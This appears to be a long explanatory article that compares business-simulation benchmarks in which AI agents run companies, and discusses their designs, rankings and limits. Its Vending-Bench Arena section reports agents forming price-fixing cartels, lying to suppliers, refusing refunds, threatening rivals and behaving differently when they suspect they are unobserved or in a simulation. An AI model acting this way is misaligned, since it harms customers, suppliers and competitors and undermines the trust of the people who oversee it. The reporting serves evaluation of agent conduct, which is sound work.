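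The best agent, Qwen3.5-9B, was one of the smallest. It survived 80% of its runs and averaged $78.8 million on a score that combines the company's value and its cash. Persistence may explain this better than judgement, since it requested money about 16 times per run and succeeded about a quarter of the time. Han and colleagues didn't test a simple rule of requesting money every month while the economy is good. A company run that way might survive as often.

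Two finance professionals also played, and both survived, with an average score of $152.2 million. They closed the books in 94% of months and built up more than $150 million in cash before the downturn. But if they were the same two experts who checked the simulator's full output for Han and colleagues, they may have known that a recession was coming and roughly when. In both pairs, one person had at least eight years of experience and the other at least 14.

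### Retries, practice and changed markets

Skyfall AI, a start-up that builds software to run businesses, also compared AI agents with people. Its paper, *Mini Amusement Parks (MAPs)* (Aroca-Ouellette, Berlot-Attwell and colleagues, 2025), describes a simulated park in which the agent takes one action each morning, such as building a ride, hiring a mechanic or setting a research goal. A game lasts 50 days on the easy setting and 100 on the medium setting, which also requires research to unlock better rides, shops and staff. Six language models each played nine games per setting, using three random seeds on each of three park layouts.

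GPT-5 did best, with 8.8% of the human score on the easy setting and 4.4% on the medium one. The human score comes from an online leaderboard whose players could retry the same park and share strategies, whereas the agents had the manual and one attempt. Aroca-Ouellette and colleagues acknowledge this and call the human score an upper bound. They report that experts score 15.3 times as high as GPT-5 on the medium setting, but that headline figure uses GPT-5's score after 100 days of practice (6.5%). Without practice, the ratio is about 23. Practice lowered the scores of most other models, because they often took notes that repeated the manual or wrongly attributed chance results to a cause.

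The agents also planned badly. Models other than GPT-5 researched an expensive roller coaster in 14 games but built it in only one. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro waited on more than 40% of turns. All these models date from 2025, so the scores are out of date, but the comparison with simpler programs is still useful. A small program trained only on this game, with fixed rules for choosing locations and prices, scored 7.8% on the easy setting, almost as much as GPT-5.

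MAPs has random visitors but no sudden market changes. Skyfall's later benchmark, Morpheus, adds them. According to gmagazine, the simulated businesses in Morpheus never reset, and conditions shift without warning, for example when low demand starts to arrive in bursts. Skyfall has evaluated agents in two of Morpheus's five environments. Clubic's *Ces anciens de Microsoft vont racheter une société* reports that models such as GPT-5.5 and Gemini did well in stable conditions but worse once a rival launched a product or customers changed their behaviour.

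A new rival hurts companies run by people too, so the decline shows a weakness in the agents only if a good manager would have lost less. The upper bound used in Morpheus doesn't help much in estimating what a good manager would have lost, since it assumes no failures.

Skyfall also sells an alternative to the models it tests. In July 2026 it announced that it would overcome the limits of language models with "Enterprise World Models", which predict how a decision will affect the whole company. In November it introduced an "AI CEO" called Steve that uses them. The results from MAPs only partly support this approach. GPT-5 Nano's score more than tripled when it could test its plans in a perfect copy of the game. When it used a language model to predict the results instead, its score on the easy setting fell from 0.29% to 0.06%. Real companies have no perfect copy in which to test plans, so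 the product's value depends on how accurate Skyfall's predictions are.

### How the designs compare

| Simulation | Length | What the agent decides | Hidden information | Changing conditions | Employees | Human comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vending-Bench 2 | 1 year | Stock, prices and suppliers | Dishonest suppliers, demand | Seasons, weather | One helper | None |
| CEO-Bench | 500 days | Prices, advertising, product, support, sales | Customers' budgets and satisfaction | Tastes, rivals, economy | None | None |
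| YC-Bench | 1 year | Contracts and staffing | Dishonest clients | Almost none from outside | Eight, who never leave | None |
| MerchantBench | 1 year | Products and prices | Demand, product quality | Real seasonal demand, supplier problems | None | Three beginners |
| EnterpriseArena | 11 years | Fundraising and accounts | True finances until the books are closed | Boom, recession, recovery | None to manage | Two professionals |
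| MAPs | 50 or 100 days | Rides, shops, staff, research | Visitors' needs | Random visitors | Cleaners, mechanics, specialists | Players with retries |

The lengths are misleading, because a simulated year takes much less than a year of work. The people in MerchantBench each finished their year in five days, or 40 hours at eight hours a day. A game of MAPs takes a person about 50 minutes. EnterpriseArena covers 11 years but requires only 132 decisions, each with three options, and the professionals looked something up only about once every five simulated months. In METR's terms, these are tasks of between an hour and a week. They test whether an agent can cope with delayed results and a long record, but they take far less than the 2,000 hours of a working year.

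### Conflicting rankings and similar failures

YC-Bench and EnterpriseArena have four models in common, and GLM-5 did best of the four in both. In YC-Bench, the other three ranked GPT-5.4 first, Qwen3.5-397B second and Gemini 3.1 Pro third, and in EnterpriseArena that order was reversed. With three to five runs per model, luck could account for some of this, but GPT-5.4 never went bankrupt in YC-Bench and always did in EnterpriseArena. GPT-5.4 did nothing in EnterpriseArena, which allowed that, while YC-Bench's instructions told the agent to keep contracts running at all times.

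The results also agree in part, since GPT-5.6 Sol beat Opus 4.8 in both CEO-Bench and MerchantBench. But it went bankrupt in two of its three CEO-Bench runs, while in MerchantBench's simple harness its results varied less than any other model's, so an owner couldn't have predicted the model's reliability in one business from its record in the other.

Researchers could separate the effect of the business from that of the harness by running the same models in several businesses under the same rules. *EcoGym* (2026) is built this way, with vending, freelance work and running an online platform in one framework. No one has tested the newer models GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5.5 or Gemini 4 in any of the four simulations in this section, so the ranking of models may have changed again.

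The failures are more consistent across simulations than the rankings. In all four, some agents stopped acting while there was still plenty to do, as many did in the first Vending-Bench. Some agents ignored a correct diagnosis they had written down, and others wrote down a false one and followed it for months. A larger memory doesn't reliably fix these failures. When He and colleagues let four models see more of their history, three did best with 30 turns and one with 20, and all four did worse with 40 or 50.

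Results also varied widely between runs of the same model. On the easy setting of MAPs, the standard deviation of GPT-5's results was almost as large as their average. This variation matters more in EnterpriseArena than in MerchantBench. Most of the models that ever survived in EnterpriseArena did so in only one run out of five, while even the weaker agents in MerchantBench usually made money. An agent that reliably earns a modest profit could be useful to a small business. Running a large company also requires growth, and beginners achieved far more growth in MerchantBench than any agent did.

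The simulations leave out most of what makes employees difficult to manage. In YC-Bench, the agent can't hire or dismiss anyone, and nobody resigns or disagrees with it. In MAPs, the agent can hire staff but doesn't have to persuade them of anything. There is no board to convince either, and the designers have already chosen the goal.

Competition is mostly missing too. MerchantBench's customers respond to the agent's prices, but no other shop lowers its prices in reply. Even in CEO-Bench, rivals are events produced by a formula. An agent can therefore do well in any of these simulations without facing an opponent that adapts to its strategy.

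## Agents competing in the same market

*CEO Arena* (Yan, Huo and colleagues, 2026) puts eight companies in one simulated market and has different language models run them, including the more recent GPT-6 Astra. The opponents here do adapt, because each is another agent trying to sell to the same customers.

### Eight companies and one pool of customers

Every company starts with $500,000 in cash and some inventory, and the market runs for 500 simulated days. All eight companies sell the same three products, which start at $40, $75 and $135. Once a week, each agent sets its prices, restocking targets and advertising budgets. It can also pay for better products, more capacity or market research, and bid for contracts from business customers. It sees its rivals' prices but not their accounts, inventory or plans. The simulation waits for all eight agents to finish before moving on, so a fast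 model has no advantage.

Many decisions take effect after a delay. New stock arrives after five to ten days, new capacity takes three to seven weeks, and a large project to improve the products typically takes 45 to 150 days. As in CEO-Bench, the harness clears the agent's history every week and leaves it a memory file.

On an ordinary day there are about 690 possible sales, however many companies are still in business. Each product on offer has a weight, which rises with its quality, the company's past service and its advertising, and falls with its price. The weights determine what a customer does:

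chance of choosing an offer = its weight / (weight of buying nothing + weights of all offers)

Suppose each of the eight companies makes one offer with a weight of 1, and buying nothing has a weight of 2. The weights add up to 10, and each company makes 69 sales a day. If one company cuts its price enough to double its weight, the total becomes 11 and its sales rise to about 125. Of the extra 56 sales, about 44 come from its seven rivals and about 12 from people who would otherwise have bought nothing. The rivals can cut their own prices the following week.

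A company's score is its final cash plus the quick-sale value of its stock, minus the $516,000 that its cash and stock were worth at the start.

### Putting a fixed rule in an agent's seat

The score doesn't reveal what an agent did to its rivals. To measure that, Yan and colleagues used a method they call matched replacement:

1. They run the market with eight agents and record all eight scores.
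2. They put a rule-based baseline in one agent's seat and run the market again with the same seed. The other seven models keep their seats but can respond differently to their new competitor.
3. They subtract the second set of scores from the first.

Suppose agent A scores +$100,000 in the first run, while its seven rivals lose a combined $600,000. In the second run, the baseline takes A's place and scores −$40,000, while the rivals lose $500,000. A's private gain is its score minus the baseline's, or $140,000. Its externality, meaning its effect on the other companies' results, is −$100,000, because they lost $100,000 more with A in the market than with the baseline. The sum of the two is $40,000, which is how much A improved the market's total result.

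The baseline keeps its prices at their starting level and spends $175 a day on product development, advertising, reliability and customer support. Like CEO-Bench's baseline, it is the best of 24 versions.

Yan and colleagues ran nine line-ups on three seeds each. One line-up had all eight agents, and in each of the other eight the baseline replaced a different agent. This produced 27 markets and 216 company results, with 24 for each agent and 24 for the baseline. Amounts in the table are in thousands of dollars.

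| Player | Average score | Bankruptcies (of 24) | Private gain | Effect on seven rivals | Effect on whole market |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | +116.94 | 0 | +116.36 | +350.33 | +466.68 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | +98.44 | 0 | +131.55 | −221.22 | −89.66 |
| Qwen 3.8 Max | +8.04 | 0 | +23.28 | +133.64 | +156.92 |
| Rule-based baseline | −47.30 | 0 | | | |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | −114.50 | 1 | +13.62 | −97.82 | −84.20 |
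| Gemini 3.8 Flash | −119.79 | 0 | −53.09 | +108.87 | +55.78 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | −159.33 | 3 | −54.96 | −518.29 | −573.25 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | −314.36 | 3 | −327.00 | −131.05 | −458.05 |
| Doubao Seed 1.8 | −434.88 | 9 | −460.22 | −179.67 | −639.88 |

(DeepSeek V4 Flash can have a positive private gain and still rank below the baseline because the private gain compares only three pairs of markets, while the average score covers all 24 results.)

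Of the 216 results, 145 were losses and 16 were bankruptcies. The average company lost about $107,000, a fifth of its initial value. Astra's average gain was 23% over the 500 days, or about 16% a year.

The leading agents' scores were fairly consistent when Yan and colleagues ran all nine line-ups twice more on one of the seeds. Astra came first both times. Sol made money both times but ranked below Qwen once. Qwen's average was negative in two of the three sets of runs on that seed, so its small overall profit may be luck.

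Three agents beat the baseline here, whereas none did in CEO-Bench's July results. Yan and colleagues had first tested the baseline against eight companies that also followed fixed rules, and it made about $79,500 on average. Against the agents it lost $47,300, even though it had one fewer rival for the same number of customers. The two tests used different seeds, but the most likely reason for the drop is that the agents competed harder than the fixed-rule companies, which all spent as little on advertising and development as the baseline did.

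Sol's reliability also changed from one test to the other. It never went bankrupt in 24 attempts here, unlike in CEO-Bench.

### What Astra and Sol did to their rivals

Compared with the baseline in the same seat, Sol gained slightly more for itself than Astra did, but Sol's rivals lost more than Sol gained. Astra's rivals did better with Astra than with the baseline. All three markets with eight agents still lost money overall, so Astra only reduced the total loss.

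Astra does not seem to have helped its rivals on purpose. Yan and colleagues examined the agents' notes and accounts and found that Sol spent more than Astra on advertising and capacity and won more customers. Rivals lost revenue to both, but they cut their spending by more than the lost revenue when Astra was in the market, and by less when Sol was. A competitor that made them cautious may have been an advantage to agents that tended to overspend. Yan and colleagues present this as a hypothesis and have not tested it.

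In repeated runs on one seed, with the same models facing the same random events, Sol harmed its rivals more consistently than Astra helped them. Adding up the effects on individual rivals in the study's appendix shows that Sol cost its rivals $333,000, $347,000 and $320,000 in these runs. Astra benefited its rivals by $366,000 and $313,000 in two runs but cost them $168,000 in the third. On one of the other seeds, however, Sol's rivals gained about $197,000.

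The results also depend on the baseline. Yan and colleagues also compared each agent with a company that never changes its initial settings. Against that baseline, on the repeated seed, Astra cost its rivals about $152,000 and Sol about $354,000. So there is decent evidence that Sol hurts its competitors, but much weaker evidence that Astra helps them.

The study's evidence about particular pairs of agents is weaker still. Yan and colleagues have five measurements for each of the 56 pairings of an agent with a rival it might affect. They single out four pairs whose average effect is larger than the standard deviation of the five measurements, including Sol's harm to Claude Sonnet 5. If no agent affected any other, and the measurements were independent and followed a bell curve, about 9% of the pairs would still pass that test by chance, which is five pairs, one more than they found.

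### Who was missing, and what the scores ignore

The panel leaves out several of the strongest models. Its only Claude is Sonnet 5, so its eighth place says little about Anthropic's larger models, such as Opus 5 and Fable 5. Google's only entry is Gemini 3.8 Flash, from its line of faster and cheaper models, and there is no Grok. (Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 4 came out too late to take part.)

An agent also had to confirm its decisions each week within 32 replies and an hour of working time. If it didn't, the old settings stayed in force. The scores therefore partly measure whether a model finishes its work on time, which is a fair requirement for an executive but a different skill from commercial judgement.

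The simulation has no loans, employees or regulators, and the eight companies never compete for scarce supplies. As in CEO-Bench, unfinished projects and loyal customers are worth nothing on the last day. Yan and colleagues note that they have not tested whether the ranking would change under different assumptions about demand or delays.

The measure of the whole market adds up the companies' results and ignores their customers. If the eight agents had all agreed to double their prices, and enough customers had kept buying, the market would have looked healthier by this measure. The agents in CEO Arena couldn't make such an agreement because, unlike agents in Vending-Bench Arena, they couldn't message each other.

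### Vending machines whose owners can email each other

Vending-Bench Arena is the competitive version of Vending-Bench 2. Several agents run vending machines at the same location for a simulated year, and they can email each other, trade goods and send money. TechFeed explains that the agents know their competitors are AI systems but see only human pseudonyms, so they can't tell which model they are dealing with. They can also report one another to the management.

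Competition lowers earnings. Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) gives results for three newer models, each of which ran alone six times and then met the others in four games. (It also shows that GPT-6 Astra has overtaken Opus 5 on the single-company test, with an average of $15,515.)

| Model | Average balance alone | Average balance in the Arena |
|---|---|---|
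| GPT-6 Sol | $14,428 | $10,530 |
| Grok 4.7 | $10,537 | $7,930 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $9,235 | $8,094 |

Customers in the Arena almost always choose the cheapest option, which gives the agents a strong reason to fix prices and an equally strong reason to break the agreement. Suppose three agents buy a drink for $1 and sell 30 a day between them. If they undercut each other until the price is $1.20, they share a profit of $6 a day. If all three agree on $2.50 and sales hold up, they share $45, or $15 each. But an agent that secretly drops its price to $2.40 takes nearly all the customers and earns about $42 a day until the others notice.

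### What each model did

Andon Labs reads the agents' messages and their written reasoning as well as counting their money. Its findings cover both the single-company test and the Arena:

| Model | Price-fixing | Treatment of suppliers | Refunds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Organised a cartel | False claims about its loyalty and about rival offers | Avoided paying |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Yes | Invented quotes | Paid none |
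| GPT-5.5 | Joined cartels in one test, refused in a later one | Quoted real prices | Paid all |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Yes, but less often | No deception found | No false promises found |
| Claude Fable 5 | Started every cartel in five runs | Invented a lower offer | Not reported |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Proposed a minimum price, then undercut it | Not reported | Not reported |
| Claude Opus 5 | Made agreements and broke 11 | Invented offers | Ignored complaints |
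| Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol, Grok 4.7 | None | All three deceived them | Not reported |

According to Claude World, Opus 4.6 got a 40% discount from one supplier by saying it bought exclusively from them, at more than 500 units a month. It had in fact bought from the supplier's competitors, and it placed only one more order with that supplier. In the Arena, it persuaded all three of its rivals to join a cartel.

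Opus 5 broke 11 agreements, while GPT-5.6 Sol broke two and Kimi K3 broke one in the same contest, Vending Times reports. Many of Opus 5's were agreements to keep prices high, and customers benefit when a company breaks such an agreement by secretly lowering its prices. The count is therefore better evidence that other companies couldn't rely on Opus 5's word than that Opus 5 harmed the public. Its other conduct can't be excused in this way. *AI Model Cheats Its Way to Top Score in Vending Machine Simulation* reports that it put threats in business emails and tried to become its rivals' wholesaler in order to control them.

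Fable 5 had a similar plan to make a competitor depend on it for supplies. It also fixed prices. Andon Labs found that it called price-fixing "unethical and illegal, even in a simulation", then proposed it later in the same run and considered passing it off as "market stabilization". In other business simulations that Andon Labs runs internally, Fable 5 formed cartels in 9 of 12 runs and Opus 4.8 in 4 of 12. If the two models were equally inclined to collude, a gap at least this large would occur by chance about one time in ten. Fable 5 sent about six times as many emails to other agents as Opus 4.8 did, which gave it more chances to collude, but the share of its emails that proposed coordination was also more than twice as high.

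Fable 5 refused to commit insurance fraud even when Andon Labs tried to make it. Andon Labs tentatively explains this by suggesting that the model avoids the misconduct that is easiest to detect, rather than the misconduct that does the most harm. If so, a company's auditors would find less misconduct than they should.

Opus 4.8 had the mildest record of the recent Claude models, but it still fixed prices. In one run it raised the prices of its main drinks by about 34% as part of a deal, and it often threatened rivals with a price war if they abandoned the agreed price. Andon Labs did not find it lying to suppliers or trying to control competitors. When Opus 4.8 turned down a cartel, it tended to cite the risk of punishment, whereas the older Claude Sonnet 4.5 had cited honesty and integrity. An agent that is honest mainly because it fears punishment may become dishonest when it thinks it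 isn't being watched.

The newest models don't form cartels, but they mistreat suppliers in new ways. Opus 5.5 makes up price histories and falsely claims that suppliers agreed to terms. GPT-6 Sol keeps goods it hasn't paid for. Grok 4.7 has a written policy of not telling a supplier that it has sent the same order twice.

An agent could be honest and still win. GPT-5.5 refunded every customer and quoted only real prices, and it earned more in the Arena than Opus 4.7. Agents also didn't need to refuse refunds to win. Andon Labs estimates that refusing them saved at most about $424 a run, less than 4% of the $11,182 that Opus 5 averaged on its own. Lying to suppliers may be worth more, as Opus 4.6's discount suggests, but nobody has measured how much Opus 5 or GPT-6 Sol would have earned without lying to them.

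### Two objections to these findings

The instructions encourage bad behavior. They tell the agent to "do whatever it takes" to have as much money as possible after a year, and in at least one version of the Arena they threaten to shut down the less profitable agents, according to *Andon Labs*, a reference page on the company. A person given these instructions might reasonably think that bluffing was allowed.

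But the instructions don't explain why some models lied and others didn't, since GPT-5.5 was also told to maximise its balance and still paid its refunds. An honest employee who hears "whatever it takes" also assumes that it excludes fraud. Researchers could easily rerun the test with an added sentence telling the agent to obey the law and keep its promises. If that stopped the misconduct, a company could largely prevent it with better instructions; otherwise, the company would have to monitor the agent constantly.

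The other objection is that the agents may know that no real people are harmed. Fable 5 reasoned that it could skip a payment to customers because they were "part of the simulation anyway". According to notes on his talk (AI Engineer, 2026), Lukas Petersson of Andon Labs said that models behave differently when they recognise a simulation, so an evaluator then can't tell how they would treat a real customer. This is one reason Andon Labs also gives agents real businesses to run.

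The effect could go either way. Opus 4.8 sometimes declined to collude because it thought the designers might have programmed a punishment for collusion. It might take more risks in a real business, where it would not expect one.

Andon Labs replies that it is unclear whether models can reliably tell a simulation from reality. This is the strongest reason to take the results seriously, because an agent running a real shop also sees only emails, order records and account balances, much like those in the test. If it wrongly decides that the shop is a simulation, real customers won't get their refunds. Andon Labs' co-founder concludes that even the most advanced models can't yet be trusted to run real businesses without human supervision.

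Anthropic's assessment of Opus 5 seems very different from Andon Labs'. In July, TechFeed reports, Anthropic announced that the model had the lowest rate of deceptive behaviour of any of its recent models, and Andon Labs' findings became news within days. The two also disagreed in June. Andon Labs called Fable 5 a partial step backward from Opus 4.8, while Anthropic rated the behaviour of Mythos 5, a closely related model it assessed alongside Fable 5, as roughly comparable to Opus 4.8's.

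Both companies could be right about Opus 5, since a model that rarely deceives people across a wide range of situations can still do so often when it competes for money under orders to win. Although Anthropic's broad assessment is more useful for choosing a chatbot, Andon Labs' test is more relevant to an owner who wants an agent to run a company, because the agent would be in that kind of situation every working day.

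### The cost of misconduct in a large company

The sales formula in the first Vending-Bench had no term for how customers felt about past treatment. If Vending-Bench 2 works the same way, an agent that leaves a refund unpaid keeps the money without losing later sales. A bad reputation would hurt a large company far more than a simulated vending machine, because the company's suppliers can demand payment in advance or stop delivering, and its customers read about each other's complaints.

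Suppose a company makes $100 million a year in profit and could make $4 million more by refusing refunds. If that policy carried a 5% chance each year of a scandal that cost the company a full year's profit, the expected loss would be $5 million a year, so the policy would be a bad choice even for an owner who cared only about profit. An agent judged on this year's balance would probably choose it anyway, since most years would pass without a scandal.

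Price-fixing carries larger risks. The European Commission can fine a company up to 10% of its worldwide annual revenue for it. For a company with revenue of $13.1 billion, the average in Porter and Nohria's study of chief executives, the maximum fine would be $1.31 billion. Executives, unlike agents, can go to prison for price-fixing in the United States. Prosecutors could also read written reasoning like that of Fable 5, which called its plan illegal before carrying it out.

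## Tests of executive judgement and of directing others

In the simulations so far, no colleague tells the agent that it is wrong. A real chief executive hears from a finance chief who wants to save money and a marketing chief who wants to spend it, must choose between them, and then needs both to carry out the decision. Researchers have tested parts of this work separately, mostly on a small scale.

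### Four advisers and one budget

In *Can LLMs Be CEOs?*, Dai, Peng and colleagues (2026) tested how language models weigh conflicting advice. Their test, also called CEO-Bench, is unrelated to the simulated start-up of the same name. The model plays the chief executive of an imaginary company with several business units and decides how much capital to move between them.

The model has four advisers, the chiefs of finance, technology, operations and marketing. Each has a different priority and some private information. For example, the finance chief may know that lenders are becoming stricter, while the marketing chief knows that demand will soon fade. Each adviser recommends an allocation, names the main risk and says what would make them oppose a plan. The model also receives information about the company's finances, each unit's prospects, the limits on what it may move and the decisions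 from earlier rounds.

In the version that Dai and colleagues ran, however, a single model simulates all four advisers and makes the chief executive's decision in one pass. That model therefore has all the advisers' private information, and no adviser can withhold it or argue back.

A plan's score doesn't depend on what happens to the company afterwards. For most scenarios, Dai and colleagues decided in advance on several acceptable strategies, such as rapid growth or gradual rebalancing. Each strategy has a range for the amount of capital to move and a list of suitable units. A program then scores the model's plan on four criteria:

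- **Role integration:** it reflects trade-offs between the advisers instead of following one of them.
- **Boldness:** the size of the shift suits the company's condition.
- **History:** it takes earlier rounds into account.
- **Validity:** it obeys the hard limits, for example that the amounts removed and added must match.

No language model does the marking, so the same plan always gets the same score. But the score measures agreement with the researchers' idea of a good plan. They emphasised boldness partly because of an analysis of 1,600 firms by the consultancy McKinsey, in which firms that moved more than half of their capital spending between units over a decade created much more value. This is a correlation, and firms with good new opportunities have more reason to move money.

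### One round at a company short of cash

One company in the test, C3, has four units. The market for Unit C is growing fast, but the company has only enough cash for 8.2 months, and its debt is 3.1 times its yearly operating earnings. The advisers disagree:

1. The finance chief warns that a large shift could lead lenders to review the company's loans.
2. The technology chief wants to invest in Unit C but says that it can't absorb more than 6% of the company's capital without new infrastructure.
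3. The operations chief says that Unit B's service is already fragile.
4. The marketing chief wants to move 20–25% now, before demand fades.

If the company had $100 million to distribute, the marketing chief would move at least $20 million, and the technology chief would put no more than $6 million into Unit C for now. The five models answered as follows:

| Model | Capital moved | Main reason | Score |
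|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B | 12% | The loans matter more than speed | 85 |
| Gemma 4 27B | 14% | Fund Unit C now, and move the rest later | 82 |
| Qwen-Plus | 7% | Financial stability | 68 |
| Nemotron Nano 9B | 6% | Stable operations | 61 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 21% | The chance to grow comes first | 54 |

Dai and colleagues fault Claude 3.5 Haiku for adopting the marketing chief's view almost entirely, and Qwen-Plus and Nemotron for being too cautious. The criticism of Claude is fair, but the criticism of the other two is debatable, because Nemotron's 6% was the only plan certain to stay within the technology chief's limit, and a chief executive with eight months of cash could defend it. Gemma scored 82 with a plan that apparently put its 14% into Unit C, more than twice the limit.

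The scoring looks odder for another company, C7. Earlier rounds had steadily raised funding for its Unit E before a shock shrank that unit's potential market by 35%. Claude 3.5 Haiku moved only 3% of the capital and scored 35, while Qwen-Plus moved 22% and scored 88. Across the five models, the more capital a model moved, the higher it scored. Dai and colleagues call GPT-OSS-20B's plan the most nuanced because it moved 15% in stages to limit the disruption that the operations chief feared, but their program ranked it third.

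### What the scores show

| Model | Overall score | Role integration | Boldness | Valid plans (of 13) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 27B | 73.9 | 78 | 70 | 13 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 71.9 | 81 | 68 | 13 |
| Qwen-Plus | 67.2 | 74 | 61 | 12 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 65.8 | 69 | 63 | 11 |
| Nemotron Nano 9B | 63.9 | 66 | 58 | 11 |

Excessive caution was the most common error, in 21 of the 65 plans. Thirteen plans sent money to the wrong units, ten contradicted earlier decisions, and only five broke a hard limit. The weaker models sometimes treated each round as a new problem, funding a unit in one round and cutting it in the next.

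The five models that Dai and colleagues call "frontier" are all small or old, so the scores are weak evidence of how GPT-6 Astra or Claude Opus 5.5 would perform. Each model attempted each of the 13 scenarios once, which makes a two-point lead meaningless. No person took the test, so we don't know whether 74 is better or worse than an experienced executive would score.

There are also signs that the test doesn't measure what it should. All five models scored higher on the scenarios labelled "fragile" than on those labelled "easy". Dai and colleagues conclude that models which engage more deeply with conflicting advice tend to act less decisively. Yet across the five models, the rank correlation between role integration and boldness is 0.8, so the models that integrated advice better also tended to score higher on boldness. (The boldness score measures whether a shift suits the company, not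 its sheer size, so a trade-off could still exist within individual decisions.)

### Models against students and managers

Other experiments do compare models with people. The best known used GPT-4o, a model from 2024, so it is now mainly of historical interest. Cambridge Judge Business School's *New research* (2024), which summarises a Harvard Business Review article, reports that 344 people took part between February and July 2024. They were students at Asian universities and managers at a South Asian bank. Each ran a car company in a game modelled on the American market, and had to raise the company's market value for as long as they could without a virtual board dismissing them.

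GPT-4o did better than the people on most measures, including profitability and market share, but coped badly with unexpected events. The board dismissed GPT-4o first, the executives next and the students last, TechSpot reports. heise online's *AI as boss* says GPT-4o was compared only with the best two students and the best two managers. Those four were roughly the top 1% of the players, so the result doesn't show that GPT-4o would have been dismissed sooner than a typical manager. The researchers' start-up designed the game, and no one seems to have published a repeat of the test with a newer model.

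*How Well Can AI Do Strategy?* (Allen and McDonald, 2026) compared 34 models with 249 MBA students in a game about running a battery maker. The company's old type of battery brings in 80% of revenue at the start, and a new technology brings in the rest. Each year for eight years, the player sets prices, forecasts sales and divides a small research budget. Cheap foreign competition hits the old business in about year four, whatever the player does. The new technology can replace the old business, but only after several years of steady investment. The choice is a little like Nvidia's bet on CUDA, but the game's designers made sure that a well-timed bet can pay off.

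The game dismisses a player whose sales fall 50% below forecast in any year, or who loses money three years running. Business schools use the game widely, so Allen and McDonald renamed the company and its products to stop the models from recalling a solution. In a check with six models, four could explain how to win when given the game's real name, but none could when given the false one.

The main score gives equal weight to total profit, total revenue and final-year revenue from the new technology. OpenAI's o3-mini did best, and several other models from early 2025 also beat the students' average. The newer GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 fell below it. GPT-5 made good profits from the old batteries but neglected the new technology, and at one point decided to pause all research on it "due to long lead times". The newer models also favoured the old batteries over the new technology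 in an easier mode without dismissals.

This doesn't prove that newer models are worse strategists. The instructions didn't say whether to pursue profit, revenue or growth, so GPT-5 could reasonably favour profit, and it would have ranked higher on profit alone. The students weren't given a goal either, but their course covered disruptive technologies, which probably prepared them for the twist. When Allen and McDonald told the models to emphasise the new technology, the trend reversed, and newer models tended to do better than older ones. GPT-5 improved slightly, while o3-mini invested so heavily that the game dismissed it early.

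But boards rarely spell out such priorities, and part of a chief executive's job is to work out what the company needs. A chief executive who hands over a profitable company with a dying product has not done the job well. Allen and McDonald tested their newest models in December 2025, so it is not known whether current models make the same mistake.

The designers of any game like this know which strategies pay off. *The Strategic Foresight of LLMs* (2026) criticises Allen and McDonald's test for this and uses real ventures instead. Felipe Csaszar, Aticus Peterson and Daniel Wilde chose 30 live crowdfunding projects that had started after the models' training data ended. The models compared the projects two at a time to predict which would raise more money. The human participants were 346 managers and three investors with MBA training, according to the University of Michigan's *AI outperformed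 humans in a prediction tournament featuring technology ventures*. The leading models predicted significantly better than the people.

This is the best evidence that models can have good commercial judgement, since nobody knew the answers in advance. But it covers only picking winners from outside, and a chief executive also has to make the chosen project succeed. In a published debate, Csaszar himself argues in *Can AI Do Strategy?* (2026) that AI can do strategy if people make strategy verifiable, but not by having a chief executive ask a model for the next move. The BCG Henderson Institute, a consultancy's research arm, adds that real executives face problems that nobody has framed for them, often with inaccurate data.

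### When a team of agents is worth its cost

An agent in charge of a large company would probably delegate much of the work to other agents. A bigger team can do more at once but also has more to coordinate. If everyone in a team of n talks to everyone else, the number of pairs is n(n − 1)/2, which is 28 for a team of eight and 1,770 for a team of 60. If 60 workers each talk only to a manager, there are 60 pairs, but the manager may become a bottleneck.

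The engineer Fred Brooks made this argument about human programmers in *The Mythical Man-Month* (1975). *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026) applies it to agents and reports that a team's efficiency, measured in tokens, does not change in proportion to its size, and that a clear structure limits coordination overhead.

*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (2025) measures that cost for four kinds of team, compared with a single agent:

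| Team | Extra cost |
|---|---|
| Agents work separately | 58% |
| Agents talk to each other | 263% |
| One agent directs the others | 285% |
| One agent directs, and the others also talk | 515% |

A team with a manager therefore costs 3.85 times as much as one agent. For about the same money, a company could have one agent try the task four times. If each attempt has an independent 50% chance of success, and somebody can recognise a correct result, the company would get one 94% of the time. The managed team is worth paying for only if it does better than that.

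A manager has more to offer when an agent's repeated attempts are hard to compare or share the same mistake. Picking the right strategy from four drafts is harder than picking the program that passes its tests, and an agent that misunderstands a task will often do so on all four attempts. Teams are also more useful when the work splits into separate parts, such as studying five markets at once, because most of the team has to wait when each step depends on the last.

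Adding workers can lower a team's performance when nothing organises their work. *Searching for Synergy in Shared Workspace Human-AI Collaboration* (Kotalwar, Das and Rosé, 2026) reports this result from an experiment of 1,482 sessions in which simulated people and AI agents analysed data together. Results improved, most clearly in teams of three, when the teams had a shared memory and a designated member had to approve certain actions. It also became clearer who was responsible for what. Much of the benefit in these teams came from ordinary office procedures, which a company can impose without an exceptional manager.

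### How well agents manage other agents

In *Orchestrating Human-AI Teams* (2025), GPT-5 managed 20 simulated projects, five times each, and assigned tasks to simulated human and AI workers. One version of the manager reasoned before each action, another assigned every task at the start, and a third chose its type of action at random. Better management took far longer, averaging 46.9 hours in one comparison, against 2.7 for the random manager. Speed alone is a poor measure, because a manager can also finish early by leaving work undone, but a 17-fold difference would matter to a company that pays for computing time and has deadlines.

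*Loop-Back Authority in LLM Agent Teams* (2026) describes the direct evidence on whether a managing agent improves a team as contradictory. It points to two known weaknesses of the managed agents. They tend to comply with anyone who sounds authoritative, and repeated criticism makes them stop considering alternatives. If a managing agent wrongly rejects a sound forecast, the agent that wrote it may revise it to fit the criticism without protest. Huang brings problems to his whole group so that an expert can object, and a team of obedient agents would object much less.

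The evidence may be contradictory partly because experiments change several things at once. *Loop-Back Authority in LLM Agent Teams* changes only whether the manager can send work back, and keeps the models, tools and instructions the same. *ClawArena-Team* (2026) gives every managing model the same workers and makes some files accessible only through them, so a strong model has to delegate and can't get credit for good management by doing all the work itself. Future comparisons of managing agents should copy these controls.

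### Colleagues who can resign

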